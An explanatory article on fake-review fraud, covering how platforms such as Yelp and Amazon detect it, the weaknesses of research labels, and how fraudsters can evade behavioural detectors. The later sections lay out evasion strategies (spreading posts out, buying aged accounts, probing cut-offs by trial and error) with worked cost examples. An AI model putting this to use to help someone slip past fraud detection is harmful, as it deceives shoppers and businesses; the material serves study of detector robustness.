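# How fake-review fraudsters disguise their behaviour, and why detectors that rely on behaviour miss them

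## What does a review-fraud detector look at?

A fake review is one that someone posts to change the reputation of a product or business, not to report a real customer experience. Most are meant to promote, as when a seller pays for five-star reviews of its own goods, while others attack a competitor. Fraudsters (research papers usually call them "spammers") are the people and firms who post fake reviews. They work through many user accounts at once. Some of these controlled accounts are new, and others come from real people who sold, rented or lost them. The target is the product or business whose rating the fraudster wants to change. Review sites such as Yelp, Amazon and Trustpilot run software to detect this fraud, and much of that software judges how accounts behave, which fraudsters can change.

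Sellers and business owners pay for fake reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how they solicit five-star reviews through platforms such as Facebook in exchange for free products or commissions, while specialised websites coordinate people or bots to post them. In September 2026 Singapore's consumer regulator alleged that one provider had served about 100 businesses with AI-written reviews, paid reviewers on Telegram and a dashboard for managing ratings, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). Trustpilot (2026) reported removing 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, more than one in ten of the reviews it received according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). That count excludes fake reviews the company missed.

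A higher star rating is worth paying for because customers act on it. The usual evidence is Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), which matched Yelp ratings to restaurant revenues in Washington State. Yelp rounded each average to the nearest half star, so two restaurants with almost identical averages could show different stars. Luca compared such restaurants and found that one extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 percent, with independent restaurants accounting for the effect.

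The more genuine reviews a product has, the more fake ones it takes to move its average. Ye, Kumar and Akoglu (2016), in *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals*, cite a minimum of n/7 fake reviews to raise the average of a product with n genuine reviews by half a star. That minimum applies to a product with a one-star average. A product with 90 genuine reviews and an average of 3.6 would need 50 five-star fakes to reach 4.1. Many sites list the newest reviews first, so a burst of praise can also fill the page that customers read, even when it barely changes the average.

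### From posting to display

After a customer posts a review on Yelp, automated software evaluates it on hundreds of signals of quality, reliability and user activity, then either recommends it or doesn't. Yelp says no employee can override the software for an individual business. Recommended reviews appear on the business's page, and a link at the bottom leads to the rest. In the system that *The Groupon Effect on Yelp Ratings* (2012) describes, hidden reviews did not count towards the star rating, and a review could switch between visible and hidden as its author became more or less established on the site. Staff can also remove a review altogether, often after a user or business owner reports it.

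People posted roughly 22 million reviews on Yelp in 2025. Yelp's software recommended about 70% of them and declined to recommend 17%, staff removed 11%, and reviewers withdrew the other 2%. A year earlier, by Yelp's count, staff had removed only 3% of 21 million. The increase probably reflects account closures rather than staff reading four times as many reviews. When Yelp closes an account for deceptive behaviour, it also removes the account's reviews, and in 2025 it closed over 1.3 million accounts, mainly because of a wave of airline phone-support scams.

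Inspectors have limited time, so detectors rank cases for them to check. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the common arrangement, in which software ranks every review by a suspicion score and inspectors screen only the top k. In the paper's experiments, the cut removes the top 1%. Ye and colleagues rank products by the number and size of the anomalies in each product's timeline, so that an analyst opens the worst case first. Under either system, a fraudster can escape inspection by looking less suspicious than the cases that take up the inspectors' time.

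### Text, behaviour and the review graph

Detectors use three kinds of evidence, of which the most obvious is the review's text. Human labellers do only slightly better than chance at telling fake reviews from real ones, according to research cited in *Fact or Factitious?* (2020). Software can measure which words a review uses, how much concrete detail it gives about the visit, and how far its wording overlaps with other reviews. The overlap is usually measured with TF-IDF, which weights shared rare words more heavily than shared common ones.

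Behavioural evidence comes from metadata, the recorded facts about a review other than its text. These include the time, star rating, account and product, and the platform itself also has the device and network address. A behavioural feature is a number computed from these facts, such as the share of a product's recent reviewers who have never reviewed anything else. Another example is the regularity of the gaps between posts, since real customers post at irregular intervals and a script may post every day.

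A third signal is account age. Ye and colleagues measure it from an account's first review, not its registration, and turn it into a "youth score" that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the account ages. If the formula takes age in days, an account scores 0.54 one day after its first review and about 0.002 after a week.

Platforms can use data that outsiders never see. In 2025, Yelp placed 363 public warnings on business pages after detecting either many suspicious positive reviews from a single network address or reviews by users who may have ties to a group that trades in reviews.

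The last family is the review graph, a network that links accounts to the products they reviewed. Some graph methods look for dense blocks of links, such as the thousand formed when fifty strangers review the same twenty obscure phone chargers, because these seldom arise by chance. Others spread suspicion along the links, so that an account gains or loses credit according to its neighbours. Reviews can also be linked directly to each other. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) links two reviews if the same user wrote them, if they give the same product the same stars, or if they concern the same product in the same month. Two of these links rely on ratings and dates, so the graph and behaviour families overlap a good deal in practice.

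### Five behavioural features on a made-up month

Many behavioural detectors group one product's reviews into time windows of a week or a month and score each window as a unit. *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2018) lists the standard measurements.

Suppose a café gets ten reviews a month for eight months, and each month the counts from one star to five are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. In the ninth month it gets the usual ten, and the owner also buys ten five-star reviews. That month's total is 20, and the counts are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13.

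A detector can count the reviews in each window, here 20, and measure the change from the previous month, here +10. It may also forecast the next value from the last few and measure the error. After eight months at 10, the forecast is another 10, so the error is also 10.

Cumulative average rating is the mean of all the star ratings a product has ever received. The first 80 reviews total 288 stars, an average of 3.60. The new month adds 20 reviews and 86 stars, bringing the total to 374 stars over 100 reviews, an average of 3.74. The new month's own average is 4.30, but the older reviews pull the cumulative figure down. On a site that rounds to the nearest half star, the café still shows 3.5, and one more five-star review would raise that to 4.

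The share of positive ratings is the fraction of reviews with four or five stars. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 0.80, compared with 0.60 in an ordinary month.

Rating entropy measures how evenly reviews are spread across the five star values. The detector multiplies the share p of each value by the base-2 logarithm of p, adds up the five results and reverses the sign. Entropy is 0 if every review gives the same stars, and reaches its maximum of about 2.32 bits if all five values are equally common. The café's entropy is 2.17 in the ordinary month and 1.58 in the ninth. The detector treats only a fall in entropy as suspicious, because bought reviews bunch at one end of the scale.

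Low entropy can mislead a detector, because a popular bakery may honestly get only five-star reviews every month. Divergence from history (formally, Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) avoids this problem by comparing a product with its own past. For each star value, the detector multiplies the month's share by the logarithm of the ratio between the month's share and the all-time share, then adds the results. Ge and colleagues include the current month in the all-time figures, so the café's all-time shares for one to five stars are 0.09, 0.09, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.37. Five-star reviews contribute 0.65 × log₂(0.65/0.37), or +0.53, and the four lower values together contribute −0.30. The total is 0.23 bits, whereas any of the café's earlier months would have scored exactly 0 at the time, as would the bakery's.

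These numbers all point to fraud, but none of them proves it. The café might have hired a better cook. Ye and colleagues raise this possibility, and their method treats a jump in one lead measurement, such as the average rating or the number of positive reviews, only as an alarm. It then checks whether other measurements changed at around the same time, such as whether the share of one-time reviewers or very young accounts suddenly rose. Publicity can also cause a jump. In 2025, Yelp placed more than 1,190 "unusual activity" alerts on businesses that had attracted reviews from people with no firsthand experience after a burst of public attention. The formulas are also public, so a fraudster can choose star ratings with them in mind.

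### The research datasets

Platforms rarely share what they know about fake reviews, so most academic work reuses a few datasets. Three of them come from Yelp, and Stony Brook University hosts their descriptions.

| Dataset | Contents | Reviews | Reviewers | Businesses | Share that Yelp filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | Chicago hotels and restaurants | 67,395 | 38,063 | 201 | 13.23% |
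| YelpNYC | New York City restaurants | 359,052 | 160,225 | 923 | 10.27% |
| YelpZip | Restaurants in New York and nearby states | 608,598 | 260,277 | 5,044 | 13.22% |

Each record in these Yelp datasets holds the reviewer, the business, the date, the stars and the text. Device and network address are missing, so an academic detector has less information than Yelp does. The collectors built YelpZip by counting upwards from one New York zip code, so it covers a continuous region that extends into New Jersey, Vermont, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. It overlaps with YelpNYC, so good results on the two are not independent. The fake-or-genuine labels are Yelp's own filtering decisions, so every result that relies on them depends on how Yelp filters. Later studies often reuse the features as well as the reviews. For a fair comparison, *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) kept exactly the feature set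 that Rayana and Akoglu published in 2015.

The "Amazon" dataset differs between papers. Dou, Liu and colleagues use 11,944 users who reviewed musical instruments, with 25 features for each user and labels based on other customers' helpfulness votes. Their Yelp dataset is a graph of 45,954 hotel and restaurant reviews, with 32 features for each review and about 3.8 million links. Ge and colleagues needed long histories, so they kept 383 Amazon products, each with at least 1,000 reviews and 37 weeks of activity, for a total of almost 1.2 million reviews.

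### Recall, AUC and the cost of a false alarm

Researchers test a detector on reviews already labelled fake or genuine. Recall is the share of all fake reviews that the detector catches. If 1,000 reviews include 130 fakes and the detector catches 80 of them, its recall is 80 out of 130, or 62%. Accuracy, the share of all reviews classified correctly, would be a poor guide, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 870 of the 1,000.

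Recall depends on where the cut-off is set, and flagging everything gives 100% recall. AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake item as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine reviews score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dou and colleagues report both recall and AUC in their graph study because fakes are a small minority of the data. However, AUC gives weight to the whole ranking, including the low-ranked items that no inspector will ever open.

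The number of reviews those inspectors can check limits recall. One percent of YelpZip is about 6,100 reviews, while Yelp filtered roughly 80,000 of the reviews in that collection. If staff could check only the top 1%, they would catch less than 8% of the filtered reviews even with a perfect ranking.

A platform that lets software hide reviews without a human check, as Yelp does, has to limit false positives, the genuine reviews that the detector flags by mistake. The YelpZip dataset contains about 528,000 reviews that Yelp did not filter. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those would hide about 5,300 genuine reviews. So the practical test is the detector's recall, the share of fake reviews it catches, when false positives are kept within a limit the platform has set.

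Singhal and Pacheco (2025), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that Yelp's software disproportionately excludes reviews by less-established users from its recommendations. An honest customer who signs up to praise one dinner has a new account with a single five-star review, and its metadata looks much like that of an account a fraudster has just opened.

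## How well do behavioural features separate fake from genuine reviews?

In studies of Yelp data, models based on account behaviour beat models based on review text, usually by a wide margin. Irem Onder's study of about five million Yelp reviews, published in the *Journal of Travel Research* in October 2026, scored models on how well they picked out suspicious accounts, where 1 would be perfect. A model that used only behaviour scored 0.88, and one that used only text scored 0.71. Using both raised the score to about 0.90, so the text added little.

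The study flagged 5,901 accounts, which averaged about nine reviews in their busiest fortnight, against 1.5 for other accounts. Payment could explain the gap, because someone paid per review earns more by finishing several jobs at once, while a real diner can only review places they have visited.

However, about 15% of Elite reviewers, whom Yelp singles out for their long record of reviews, also exceeded the cutoff. Some of them may sell reviews, but others are probably customers who review every hotel and restaurant from a holiday in one evening. A platform that punished every account above the cutoff would punish these customers too.

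A cutoff that applies to any account, Elite or not, measures how suspicious the account's record looks, but it can't confirm that anyone paid for a review. If the cutoff is based on posting behaviour, then the gap between nine reviews and 1.5 is partly a result of the definition, and part of the 0.88 comes from the model learning the rule used to select the accounts. Research on fake reviews has had this problem for more than a decade.

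### Text against behaviour in 2013

For a while, text looked like better evidence than behaviour. In 2011, Ott and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 per review for 400 glowing reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, which the workers didn't have to visit. A model that counted pairs of neighbouring words could tell these from real TripAdvisor reviews with almost 90% accuracy.

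Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same method on 64,195 Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants, counting a review as fake if Yelp had filtered it. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on the Mechanical Turk reviews and tested on Yelp's was less than 55% accurate.

The paid Mechanical Turk workers had been easy to catch because they wrote differently from real guests. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much word use in fake reviews differed from that in genuine ones, on a scale where 0 means identical. The workers' reviews scored 0.274, while Yelp's filtered reviews scored 0.118 for hotels and 0.096 for restaurants. The filtered reviewers used mostly the same words as everyone else and overused only a few, such as "us", "price", "feel" and "comfort" in hotel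 reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a worker earning a dollar has little reason to make the review convincing, whereas someone promoting a particular business knows it well and has a stake in the result.

They then gave the model five facts about each review's author: the most reviews the author had posted in one day, the share with four or five stars, their average length, how far the author's ratings strayed from other people's ratings of the same business, and the closest resemblance between any two of the author's reviews. Three-quarters of the authors of filtered reviews had posted six or more in a single day. Among other authors, 90% had never posted more than three. These were the accuracies:

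| What the model used | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Five behavioural features | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Part of the gap arises because the text model judged one review at a time, while the behavioural model had a summary of the author's whole record. Two of the five "behavioural" features, length and resemblance, also come from the text. Length was the most useful feature, and removing it lowered the combined model's accuracy by 5.1 points on hotels and 4.3 on restaurants. Removing the daily review count, which captures the bursts of posts most people would look for first, lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the other features could largely replace it.

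The model would also be less reliable in use than the 86% suggests. The test contained equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, but only 14% of the full restaurant collection was filtered. At the same error rates, the model would catch about 7,300 of the 8,368 filtered reviews and wrongly flag about 8,000 of the 50,149 others. About half of its flags would therefore be wrong, at least by Yelp's labels.

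### When the filter supplies the answers

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Yelp's labels by checking whether reviewers whose reviews were filtered behaved more abnormally than other reviewers. They found that they did, and concluded that the vast majority of the labels were trustworthy. Because their behavioural features worked well, they also concluded that Yelp's filter might itself use behaviour. This weakens the first conclusion, because if Yelp hides reviews based on how reviewers behave, filtered reviews will be associated with abnormal behaviour whether or not they are fake.

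The researchers avoided a related mistake by leaving out each reviewer's friends, fans and "useful" votes. A hidden review attracts fewer of all three, so a model that used them would have been detecting the effects of filtering. But leaving them out doesn't help if the filter itself uses the remaining features.

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016), an economic study of restaurants on Yelp, gives the labels some independent support. It also treats filtered reviews, roughly 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fraud. It finds more of them where a restaurant has the most to gain from cheating, such as when it has few reviews or has recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, appear to cheat less. These patterns would be surprising if the filter picked reviews at random, so they are good evidence that many filtered reviews are fraudulent. They are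 much weaker evidence of how much fraud remains among the reviews Yelp recommends.

Suppose a fraudster runs 100 accounts. Sixty post ten reviews each in a weekend, and the other forty post about once a fortnight and mix in ordinary reviews of local cafés. The platform's filter flags bursts of reviews, so it hides the sixty and recommends the forty. Researchers use the filter's decisions as labels, counting the sixty as fake and the forty as genuine. A new detector that also flags bursts finds all sixty, and the researchers report a recall of 100%, although the true figure is 60%.

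Suppose another detector finds all 100 accounts, including the 40 disguised ones that are labelled genuine. Those 40 count as false alarms, so the detector looks less precise than the one that missed them. Training on these labels makes the problem worse, because the 40 accounts serve as examples of genuine customers. The test can't measure how well behavioural features cope with disguise, since well-disguised accounts are labelled genuine.

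Researchers who use Yelp's filtering decisions as labels also count some genuine reviews as fake, because the software sometimes filters out reviews by honest newcomers. In the 2013 study, one filtered review was enough to class its author as a "spammer", and a fifth of all reviewers fell into that group. A model that wrongly flags an honest newcomer's review is therefore scored as correct if Yelp filtered it too.

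*Social Fraud Detection Review* (2021), a survey, calls the lack of trustworthy labels the most pressing challenge and describes labels made by detectors as "near groundtruth". *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that reviews a platform has already filtered cannot, by definition, be used to learn how to find the ones that evade the filter. Researchers still use these datasets because they are public and convenient. *Feature-Context Consistency* (October 2026), for example, tests on the Yelp reviews that Dou and colleagues used, and describes the 14.5% that Yelp filtered simply as fraudulent.

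### Helpful votes as a label

Dou and colleagues counted users in the Amazon musical-instrument dataset as benign if more than 80% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as fraudulent if fewer than 20% were. *SEFraud* (2024) uses the same dataset.

An honest customer who writes "broke after a week" about a popular guitar stand may get only unhelpful votes, while a well-written fake may get plenty of helpful ones. He et al. list excessive helpfulness votes among the possible signs that a seller is manipulating a product's ratings, which would make some of the users labelled "benign" suspect. The rule also gives no label to users with between 20% and 80% helpful votes, so a model trained this way only has to separate the two extremes. A high score on this data shows that behaviour can predict whether other customers liked someone's reviews, but not that it can predict fraud.

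### Labels from job adverts

A better label would come from outside the detector's data, such as from the places where fraudsters take orders. *Behavioral Analysis of Review Fraud* (Kaghazgaran, Caverlee and Alfifi, 2017) took its labels from RapidWorkers, a lightly moderated website where anyone can advertise small paid jobs. Some adverts asked for a five-star Amazon review of a named product, with a minimum length and proof of posting. The researchers collected 100 products advertised this way between July and November 2016, then gathered everything their 5,200 reviewers had written on Amazon.

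The adverts identify products but not the paid reviewers, so the researchers treated anyone who had reviewed two or more of the advertised products as a fraudster. They reasoned that an ordinary customer would rarely pick two of them from the millions of products on Amazon. This gave 625 people. For comparison, they took about 2,800 people who had reviewed only one advertised product and whose purchase Amazon had verified.

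The fraudulent group gave more five-star ratings and posted in tighter bursts. They also wrote longer reviews, perhaps because the adverts set a minimum length. Two-thirds of their reviews used words like "I" and "my", compared with 42% for the comparison group. Few of their purchases were verified, but this difference is partly due to selection, since the researchers had chosen the comparison group for having a verified purchase.

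A year later, most of this advantage had gone. *Combating Crowdsourced Review Manipulators* (Kaghazgaran, Caverlee and Squicciarini, 2018) extended the collection to 300 products, drew its genuine reviewers from a general Amazon dataset, and included only people with at least ten reviews. The fraudulent reviewers still gave more five-star ratings and repeated themselves more, but burstiness no longer separated the groups well, and fraudulent reviews were now shorter than genuine ones. Length had been the most useful feature in the 2013 Yelp study, yet the difference in length reversed between the 2017 and 2018 studies, which shared some authors and covered the same kind of fraud on the same site. A detector tuned to the 2017 result would have had to reverse how it used length to work on the 2018 data.

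The 2018 paper attributes the weak signals to reviewers who post both honest and paid reviews from the same account. They build trust with the honest reviews and exploit it with the paid ones. An average over the whole account therefore mostly reflects honest behaviour.

### TwoFace and the company an account keeps

Kaghazgaran and colleagues therefore built TwoFace, a detector that uses the connections between reviewers instead of their behaviour. It links any two people who have reviewed the same product, then assigns suspicion scores, starting with a few known fraudulent reviewers. In each round, it passes most of every reviewer's score to the people they are linked to and returns the rest to the starting group, so people who end up with high scores are close to known fraudsters.

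The first step misses fraudsters who worked on other campaigns and share no products with the known fraudsters it starts from. To find them, TwoFace turns each reviewer's position in the network into a list of numbers, so that reviewers with similar surroundings get similar lists even if they are far apart. A standard classifier then learns from the lists, using the most suspicious reviewers from the first step as its examples of fraud. Its recall was 83% with these examples, compared with around 71% with only the original known fraudsters.

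The researchers compared TwoFace with a classifier that used ratings, burstiness, review length and repetition, and with D-Cube, a program that looks for dense blocks of people reviewing the same products in a short time. Precision, in the table below, is the share of flagged reviewers who are labelled fraudulent. The strict label applies to anyone who reviewed two or more advertised products, and the loose label to anyone who reviewed at least one.

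| Detector | Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural features | Loose | 61% | 24% |
| D-Cube (40 blocks) | Loose | 82% | 24% |
| TwoFace | Loose | 91% | 77% |
| TwoFace | Strict | 83% | 35% |

The behavioural classifier performed very poorly, with a precision of 24%. Flagging reviewers at random would have given 16%, because 6,215 of the 38,590 reviewers in the test were fraudulent by the loose label. D-Cube struggled because most campaigns are small. The average advert was for 13 reviews, and 84% were for fewer than 20, which is too few to form an obvious block.

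TwoFace's own results may overstate its accuracy, though, because its labels and its evidence both depend on which products people reviewed. People who reviewed an advertised product are labelled fraudulent, and the network links people who reviewed the same product. An honest customer who reviewed an advertised face cream is therefore labelled fraudulent and linked to every paid reviewer of that cream. Flagging that customer then counts as a correct detection.

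The loose label could count many honest customers as fraudulent. The 300 products had 21,162 reviews between them. If each was advertised once, for the average of 13 reviews, the adverts would account for about 3,900, less than a fifth. The sellers may have bought more elsewhere, but unless they bought a great many, most of the people the loose label calls fraudulent were ordinary shoppers. Kaghazgaran and colleagues take the rise in precision from 35% under the strict label to 77% under the loose one as a sign that many people who reviewed a single advertised product deserve a closer look. But precision would also rise if TwoFace were good at finding customers of advertised products, honest or not. The strict label is safer to judge by, and under it TwoFace is wrong about two in every three people it flags.

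### Labels from the sellers

He and colleagues studied sellers who buy reviews. Between October 2019 and June 2020, their research assistants visited private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers look for reviewers, and picked about 1,500 products at random from the posts. The researchers also tracked 2,714 competing products that appeared beside these in Amazon's search results. The task was to tell which products had bought reviews, so the detector judges products instead of accounts.

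A model using metadata, which here included the average rating, the time between reviews and the share with photos, had an AUC of 0.874. A model using only the words of the reviews reached 0.857, so the large lead that behaviour had over text on Yelp almost disappeared. One likely reason is that the text model used all of a product's reviews together, whereas the one in the 2013 study classified reviews one at a time. The metadata model had a clearer advantage at the cutoff the researchers used, where it caught 75% of the products whose sellers bought fake reviews, against 56% for the text model, but it also wrongly flagged about twice as many of the other products.

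Network features did slightly better than either, with an AUC of 0.890, because products with bought reviews tend to get them from the same limited pool of reviewers. Combining all the evidence raised the AUC to 0.932.

These labels are the most convincing of those described here, because the researchers saw sellers recruiting reviewers in Facebook groups. The comparison group is less certain. A competing product counts as honest if the assistants did not find it in those groups, but a seller who recruits reviewers by private message or through a firm would not appear there.

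## What makes a behavioural feature easy or hard to fake?

A behavioural detector judges an account by its recorded activity, without any record of payment or intent, and the fraudster controls much of that activity. If customers who review twice a month look genuine, a fraudster can review twice a month. A feature that separated last year's fake accounts from genuine ones almost perfectly may therefore be useless next year. How long a feature stays useful depends largely on how hard it is for fraudsters to change the behaviour it measures, and tests on past reviews don't measure that difficulty.

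### Who sets the value

Posting time, star rating and number of reviews are the easiest features to fake because the account holder alone decides them. A fraudster who learns that a detector looks for several reviews in one day can spread the same reviews over two weeks and lose only time. Mukherjee and colleagues reached about 83% accuracy on Yelp with five features, four of which the reviewer controls entirely. The fifth, how far the reviewer's ratings differ from other customers' ratings, also depends on those customers.

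Some features take time, money or equipment to fake. A fraudster who wants an old account has to wait or take over one that someone else opened years ago. A verified-purchase mark requires a purchase, although a seller who refunds the reviewer may lose little more than fees and postage. To run many accounts without visibly reusing a phone, a fraudster has to get more phones or disguise the one in use. Only the platform can see device and network records, so a fraudster can hardly know what a normal one looks like.

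Other people determine the values of the remaining features. Readers cast the helpful votes on a review, and the target's honest customers write the reviews that surround a fake one. A fraudster can't control how many honest reviews a café gets each month, and that number determines how much ten extra reviews stand out. A fraudster can fake even these features by having controlled accounts vote for one another's reviews, but this costs more as the number of accounts needed grows.

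The best measurements of how hard behaviour is to fake come from a field experiment on phone use. For *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) built an app that recorded how people in Kenya used their smartphones. They then paid participants under randomly assigned rules, based for example on how many calls they made in a week or how many texts they received. Outgoing activity was easier to change than incoming activity, which needs someone else's help, and texts were easier to manipulate than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much that length varied. If the same holds for reviews, the number of reviews should be easier to fake than the pattern of gaps between them. People who called themselves tech-savvy also found manipulation easier, so professional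 fraudsters would probably find it easier than the average participant did.

For review sites, researchers have mostly had to guess how hard each feature is to fake. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues assigned a cost to changing each of 15 features of short reviews on Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Posting more reviews or writing longer ones cost 0.1, while gaining followers cost 1. Removing a web link or phone number also cost 1, because a spam message without one may no longer bring in customers. They called the exact values "rather arbitrary".

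### Accuracy before and after fraudsters respond

Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books at home to predict success. Hardt and colleagues point out that parents who learned of this could fill an attic with unread books. The number would then be a poor predictor, although it had predicted success well in the past. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

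Researchers usually test machine-learning systems on the assumption that new cases will resemble the old ones. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues examined what happens when an opponent breaks that assumption, using email spam, where the sender faces much the same problem as a review fraudster. Their filter weighted each word by how much more common it was in spam than in legitimate mail. In a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, it missed 94 of the spam messages. When they simulated a spammer who could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

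This is a worst case, because the simulated spammer knew the weight of every word. Dalvi and colleagues gave a second filter a similar advantage by letting it know the spammer's method and costs. It worked out which messages a spammer would have altered, and how, and scored them accordingly. It missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter. A review site can't count on such results without the same knowledge of its fraudsters.

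The researchers also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, with the spammer adding words each time, and the two never reached a stable state. The spammer's favourite innocent words became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, the next filter counted them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. In the same way, a review site that retrains only on its most recent fraud could make an old disguise effective again.

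### The cheapest way past the cut-off

Suppose a detector turns an account's features, x, into a score f(x) and flags the account if the score is above a cut-off T. Changing the features from x to x′ costs the fraudster c(x, x′). The fraudster's problem is then:

minimise c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ T

A fraudster changes their behaviour to evade a detector only if the gain from passing is greater than the lowest cost of a change that works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this lowest cost the minimal adversarial cost. It is useful for comparing detectors, because a detector that can be evaded may still protect a site if evasion costs more than the fraud earns.

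A hypothetical detector scores each account as 0.5 × reviews per fortnight − 0.2 × account age in months, and flags any account that scores above 2. An account that is 3 months old and posts 9 reviews a fortnight scores 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9, so the fraudster must lower the score by at least 1.9 to avoid being flagged. In this example, the fraudster earns $5 per review, and an account costs $1 more for each month of age.

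| Reviews per fortnight | Age in months | Score | Result | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 3.9 | Flagged | None |
| 5 | 3 | 1.9 | Passes | $20 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 2.0 | Passes | $14.50 |
| 9 | 12.5 | 2.0 | Passes | $9.50 |

At these prices, a dollar spent on age lowers the score by 0.2, while a dollar of lost fees lowers it by only 0.1, so the fraudster should spend everything on age. Lowd and Meek showed that for any detector that adds up weighted features, the cheapest disguise changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, provided each feature can vary continuously and has a fixed cost per unit of change. A mixture such as the one in the third row never costs less. If age cost $4 a month, the 9.5 extra months would cost $38, and posting less would be cheaper.

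An older account is even more attractive than the table suggests, because the fraudster pays for age once but gives up four fees every fortnight by posting less. A fraudster can also gain by letting an account age, since under this rule each extra month allows another 0.4 reviews a fortnight. If a designer gives account age more weight because it predicted past fraud well, buying an older account becomes more worthwhile, unless old accounts are expensive.

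Much research on fooling machine-learning models concerns images, where the attacker tries to make changes too small for a person to notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this limit makes little sense for fraud records. Nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a "small" change to a payment record, but the switch has a price. They therefore limit how much money the attacker can spend, and allow raising a feature to cost a different amount from lowering it. For example, a fraudster can easily post more or less often but can't make an account younger.

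They also let some attacks be worth more than others. A fraudulent payment of $2,000 justifies more effort than one of $200, and a fraudster may earn far more by promoting a new hotel than a café. Their experiments showed that a defence that treats every attack as equally important can be weaker against attackers who care about profit. The defender needs only a safe underestimate of the fraudster's costs, because a detector that withstands someone who can buy account age for $1 a month will also withstand someone who has to pay $2.

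Hardt and colleagues use the same model to design a detector in advance. The designer publishes a rule, each person makes whatever changes are worthwhile, and the designer counts how many people the rule still classifies correctly. Under suitable assumptions about how hard changes are to make, the best rule scores people mainly on features that are hard to change, and raises the threshold by as much as people would find it worthwhile to raise their scores. On 7,076 Apontador reviews, half of them spam, this method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumptions about difficulty were partly wrong. The gaming was simulated, though, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

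### Four conditions that make evasion cheaper

The cost model assumes that the fraudster knows how the detector scores behaviour, and published research supplies much of that knowledge. Ge and colleagues point out that papers describe the behavioural signals in detail, and that the review-checking services Fakespot and ReviewMeta told users which signals they relied on. A platform can keep its weights secret, but *Strategic Classification* warns that they may leak or that outsiders may work them out from the results. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people also try to game rules they can't see.

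In the Kenyan experiment, participants could earn money if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners, and some of them learned how it made the guess. Disclosing this reduced performance by 17% on average for standard prediction rules, but by only 6% for rules trained to expect manipulation. Both losses are far smaller than the total failure of the 2004 spam filter. However, a firm that sells reviews has more practice and more to gain than these participants, who were ordinary phone users offered modest rewards.

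A fraudster can also learn by trial and error, because a posted review either appears or doesn't. In the made-up example, suppose a fraudster knows that three-month-old accounts survive if they post one review a fortnight and fail if they post nine. The fraudster could then test five reviews, then seven, then six. If only the account posting five survives, the limit is five.

Real detectors take far more tests. Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who could learn only whether a test message got through. In more than half of the successful runs, the spammer found a disguise that needed at most 17% more changes to the message than the minimum possible. The typical run took between about 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list of words. A review fraudster couldn't run that many tests, since each one uses up an account's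 credibility and may take days to give a result. But Lowd and Meek say that knowledge of the field can greatly reduce the number, and a fraudster who has read the research already knows which features to test. Platforms can make testing less reliable by changing their decisions later, as Yelp does when it moves a review between visible and hidden. Lowd and Meek left open how well their method would work against a filter that gives inconsistent answers.

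Platforms also leave room for evasion when they try to spare genuine customers. A holidaymaker with a three-month-old account who reviews seven restaurants in a fortnight scores 2.9 in the example. If the platform raises the cut-off to 3 to spare this person, every fraudster with an account of the same age can post seven reviews instead of five. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off before their spammer made any changes. When they raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 100 times the penalty for missing spam, the filter's false alarms fell from two to one, but the number of spam messages it missed rose from 94 to 124. At 1,000 times, it missed 165 and still had one false alarm.

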